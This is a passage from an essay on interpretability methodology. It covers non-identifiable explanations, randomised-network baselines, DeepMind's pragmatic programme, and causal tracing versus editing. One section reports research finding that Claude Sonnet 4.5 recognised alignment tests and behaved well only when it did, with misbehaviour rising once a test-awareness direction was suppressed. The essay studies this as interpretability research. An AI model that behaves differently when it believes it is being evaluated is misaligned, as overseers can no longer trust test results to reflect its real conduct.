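| X is 0, and someone sets A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X is 0, and someone sets B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If researchers ask only the questions in the top two rows, all three explanations have an average error of zero. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help them choose between "only A" and "only B", because the two are equally simple and the network would be the same if the units swapped places. If researchers ask all four questions and weight them equally, "only A" and "only B" each have an average error of 0.25, while "both" has an error of zero.

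Choosing μ is therefore choosing a construal. Asking only about outputs for ordinary inputs means adopting the predictive reading. Asking also what happens after an intervention on each inner part means adopting a map reading, and asking this about only a few of the parts means adopting a partial-map reading. D sets how close the match must be, as Weisberg's fidelity criteria do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees with Godfrey-Smith that the system does not determine these choices. Once researchers have made them, though, it is a matter of fact which explanation scores best.

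The framework adds to the idea of a construal by letting researchers ask whether their questions are enough to single out one explanation. Reading an explanation as only predictive drops some of those questions, which makes it easier to defend. But dropping questions can never reduce the number of perfect explanations, so it still has at least as many rivals. Even when the questions single out one explanation, the framework does not determine whether to believe it.

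It also separates four kinds of failure:

- Estimation error: the result depends on chance, such as which inputs the researchers happened to sample or how many tests they ran.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation in 𝓔 answers the questions badly.
- Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations answer the questions equally well.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: researchers measure one thing and draw a conclusion about another.

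The salmon result is an estimation error, which larger samples and better statistics can reduce. They would not help with the two-unit network, because "only A" and "only B" would still fit equally well however many ordinary inputs the researchers tried. The parentheses experiment risks mismatch, because a researcher who found a hierarchical head and reported that the network uses it to apply the nesting rule would be basing a causal claim on a correlation.

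*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* regards non-identifiability as the deepest problem. It recommends restricting the class 𝓔 when many explanations fit because 𝓔 is too permissive, and intervening in more ways when they fit because the network has backup pathways. The interventions to add are obvious in the two-unit network, but in a large network some backups operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would expose them. Until those interventions are known, the paper advises researchers to report the whole set of explanations that fit.

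A researcher can still choose questions on which a favourite explanation does well. The framework requires only that the choice be public, so readers have to judge whether the questions suit the use they have in mind.

### Comparison with randomised networks

A simple check for dead salmons is to apply the same method to copies of the network with random weights. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the real network and on 100 randomised copies. The estimated probability that a randomised network would do at least as well is

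p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of copies)

If none of the copies matches the real network, p is 1/101, or just under 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports this check for probes that use the activations of BERT, an early Google language model, to detect whether a film review is positive or negative. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. Random layers scramble information about the words without destroying it, and a review's words reveal a good deal about whether it is positive. Probes for parts of speech beat the randomised copies only in the middle layers.

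The check sometimes comes out positive. Earlier researchers had used a probe to recover the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations, and some took this as a sign of a world model. In a Pythia model with 160 million weights, a probe on the vectors that represent the words before the first layer already achieved an R² of about 0.45. After those vectors passed through layers with random weights, the figure fell to about 0.38. The trained layers gave better results than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was much too large to be chance. So training did add information about location, but a good part of what the probe found was already present before the first layer.

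The paper acknowledges that beating randomised networks is a low standard. Meeting it shows that training affected the result, but an explanation can pass and still describe that effect wrongly. The comparison is also limited because a network with random weights cannot do the task at all. The most informative comparisons in the parentheses experiment were between trained networks that did equally well on familiar strings but followed different rules on others.

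### The pragmatic programme

Some researchers judge an explanation by whether it helps with a practical problem. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team would work directly on problems that matter for making very capable AI safe, and would measure progress on "proxy tasks", which have a clear result that should improve only if the researchers are getting closer to their real goal. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and inventing new ones only when those fail.

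Its main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model Anthropic released in 2025. On Anthropic's existing tests for misaligned behaviour, the model misbehaved 0% of the time. This score was misleading, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations associated with awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) pointed out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple technique worked better than more complex ones.

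The example goes beyond a predictive reading because Lindsey's team intervened on an internal state and got the kind of change they expected. This supports a partial map with one inner variable. Treating 8% as the rate at which the model would misbehave if it suspected nothing also requires assuming that the subtraction changed nothing else important. One way to check this is to subtract unrelated directions of the same size.

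The team changed its approach in large part because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to approximate the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, in the hope that each direction has a single meaning. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team spent much of 2024 reducing the approximation error without knowing what a given error implied about how well anyone understood the network. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable directions would work better out-of-distribution, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders also did poorly at making networks forget things.

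Some of the first replies objected that the team's goals were too modest. One commenter on the post argued that major discoveries come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said beforehand what their theories would be used for. Others answered that most progress comes from small improvements. A long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability commented that the outcome had been foreseeable for years.

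In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh makes a different criticism, that practical tests select for the wrong thing. Studying a network's internals takes extra effort, and the pragmatic team compares the results with those of methods that ignore the internals. Research then continues because it beat those methods on some measure, whether or not it explained how the network works. yogesh concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding networks or to improving the measure.

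This criticism seems right about research whose purpose is to explain. A test that compares only results cannot distinguish a sign-matching head from a head that supports the nesting rule. The criticism is less convincing as a reason to choose one goal for all research, because a proxy task can itself require causal knowledge. If the task is to predict what a network will do after an unfamiliar intervention, good performance is evidence of at least partial knowledge of the network's causal structure. Research aimed at understanding can also end up optimising a number whose meaning nobody knows, as happened with sparse autoencoders.

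Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six current approaches, and some recent work is encouraging for the ambitious one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026) reports on work by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who argues that a network's individual neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had thought. Many had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main function. Some people at OpenAI considered this a historic breakthrough, while several interpretability researchers thought it was only fine. Mowshowitz's own view was between these. If the estimate holds up, it gives realists a natural set of parts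 to map, but they would still have to establish how those parts affect one another.

### Finding a fact and changing it

People naturally assume that knowing where a network stores a fact tells them where to change it. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues developed a method called causal tracing to find where a language model stores facts. They gave the model a phrase such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and added random noise to its representation of "Space Needle", so that it no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored the original activations in one place at a time, and concluded that the network was recalling the fact in the places where this brought "Seattle" back. They used these results to choose which layer's weights to edit, and the edit made the model give a different city.

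In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested the assumption. For many individual facts, they compared the results of causal tracing in each layer with the success of an edit to that layer. The tracing results were not useful for choosing which layer to edit to replace one fact with another, and edits often worked in layers where tracing had not located the fact. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. For one kind, the tracing results were related to success, but which layer was edited was a far better predictor.

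The network with two copying units shows how this can happen. Suppose X is 1 and noise has set both A and B to 0. Restoring A brings the output back to 1, so tracing locates the information in A. But in the undisturbed network, setting A to 0 changes nothing, because B still produces the output. Tracing shows that restoring A is sufficient for the output, but someone who wants to erase the fact needs to know which parts are together necessary for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same distinction for causal tracing in general. The effect of restoring a component has one correct value, but that value does not establish that the mechanism is located in that component.

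Later work suggests that locating components can help with editing if researchers choose them by the right criterion. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Phillip Guo and colleagues found that edits to the components that look up facts held up better under rephrased questions, and were harder to undo by further training, than edits to components chosen mainly for their effect on the output. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour. Both results fit the idea that researchers editing a network need to know how a component affects the rest of the network, as well as what information it carries.

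### What each use requires

A predictive reading is enough to flag likely failures. A company deciding which of its networks to test further before using them on out-of-order strings can treat hierarchical heads as a warning sign without knowing what the heads do. It needs a record of successful forecasts for networks that it did not use to find the sign, preferably including some with new training settings. It also has to avoid training networks to remove the sign, and should keep checking the forecasts as its training methods change.

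Editing and steering require a partial map of the network, because the engineer has to predict what an intervention will do. The map must cover the part the engineer changes and its route to the output, including any backup routes, but it can leave out the rest. The engineer can often test the map directly by making the change and measuring the result, which should include checking rephrased questions and tasks that the edit was not meant to affect. For a one-off edit, trying several layers may be quicker than explaining why one of them works. An explanation becomes more useful if the engineer has to make many edits or cannot test them all.

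Assurance about how a network will behave under new conditions demands the most from an interpretation, unless someone can check every case. Given enough time, an engineer could run one of the small transformers on all of the roughly 1.5 trillion strings of parentheses with an even length of up to 40, and so know how it behaves on them without looking inside. Nobody can run a language model on every possible input. In a method called compact proofs, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider promising, researchers turn an explanation of a network into a proof that its accuracy on specified inputs is at least some stated level. The longest such proof consists of running the network on every one of those inputs. A correct account of the mechanism allows a shorter proof because it shows which cases can be treated together, while a wrong account gives a weak guarantee. Nobody yet knows how to get informative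 guarantees for much larger networks by this method.

Without a proof, being assured of how a network will behave under new conditions requires identifying whatever parts could matter there, and evidence that this account still holds under those conditions. Interventions on familiar inputs are not enough. In the parentheses networks, flattening the attention made almost no difference on familiar strings but a large difference on unfamiliar ones, and a quarter of the sign-matching heads changed what they attended to. An engineer who cannot obtain the new inputs can at least construct some that differ from the training data in the relevant way, as Li and colleagues did, and repeat the interventions on those.
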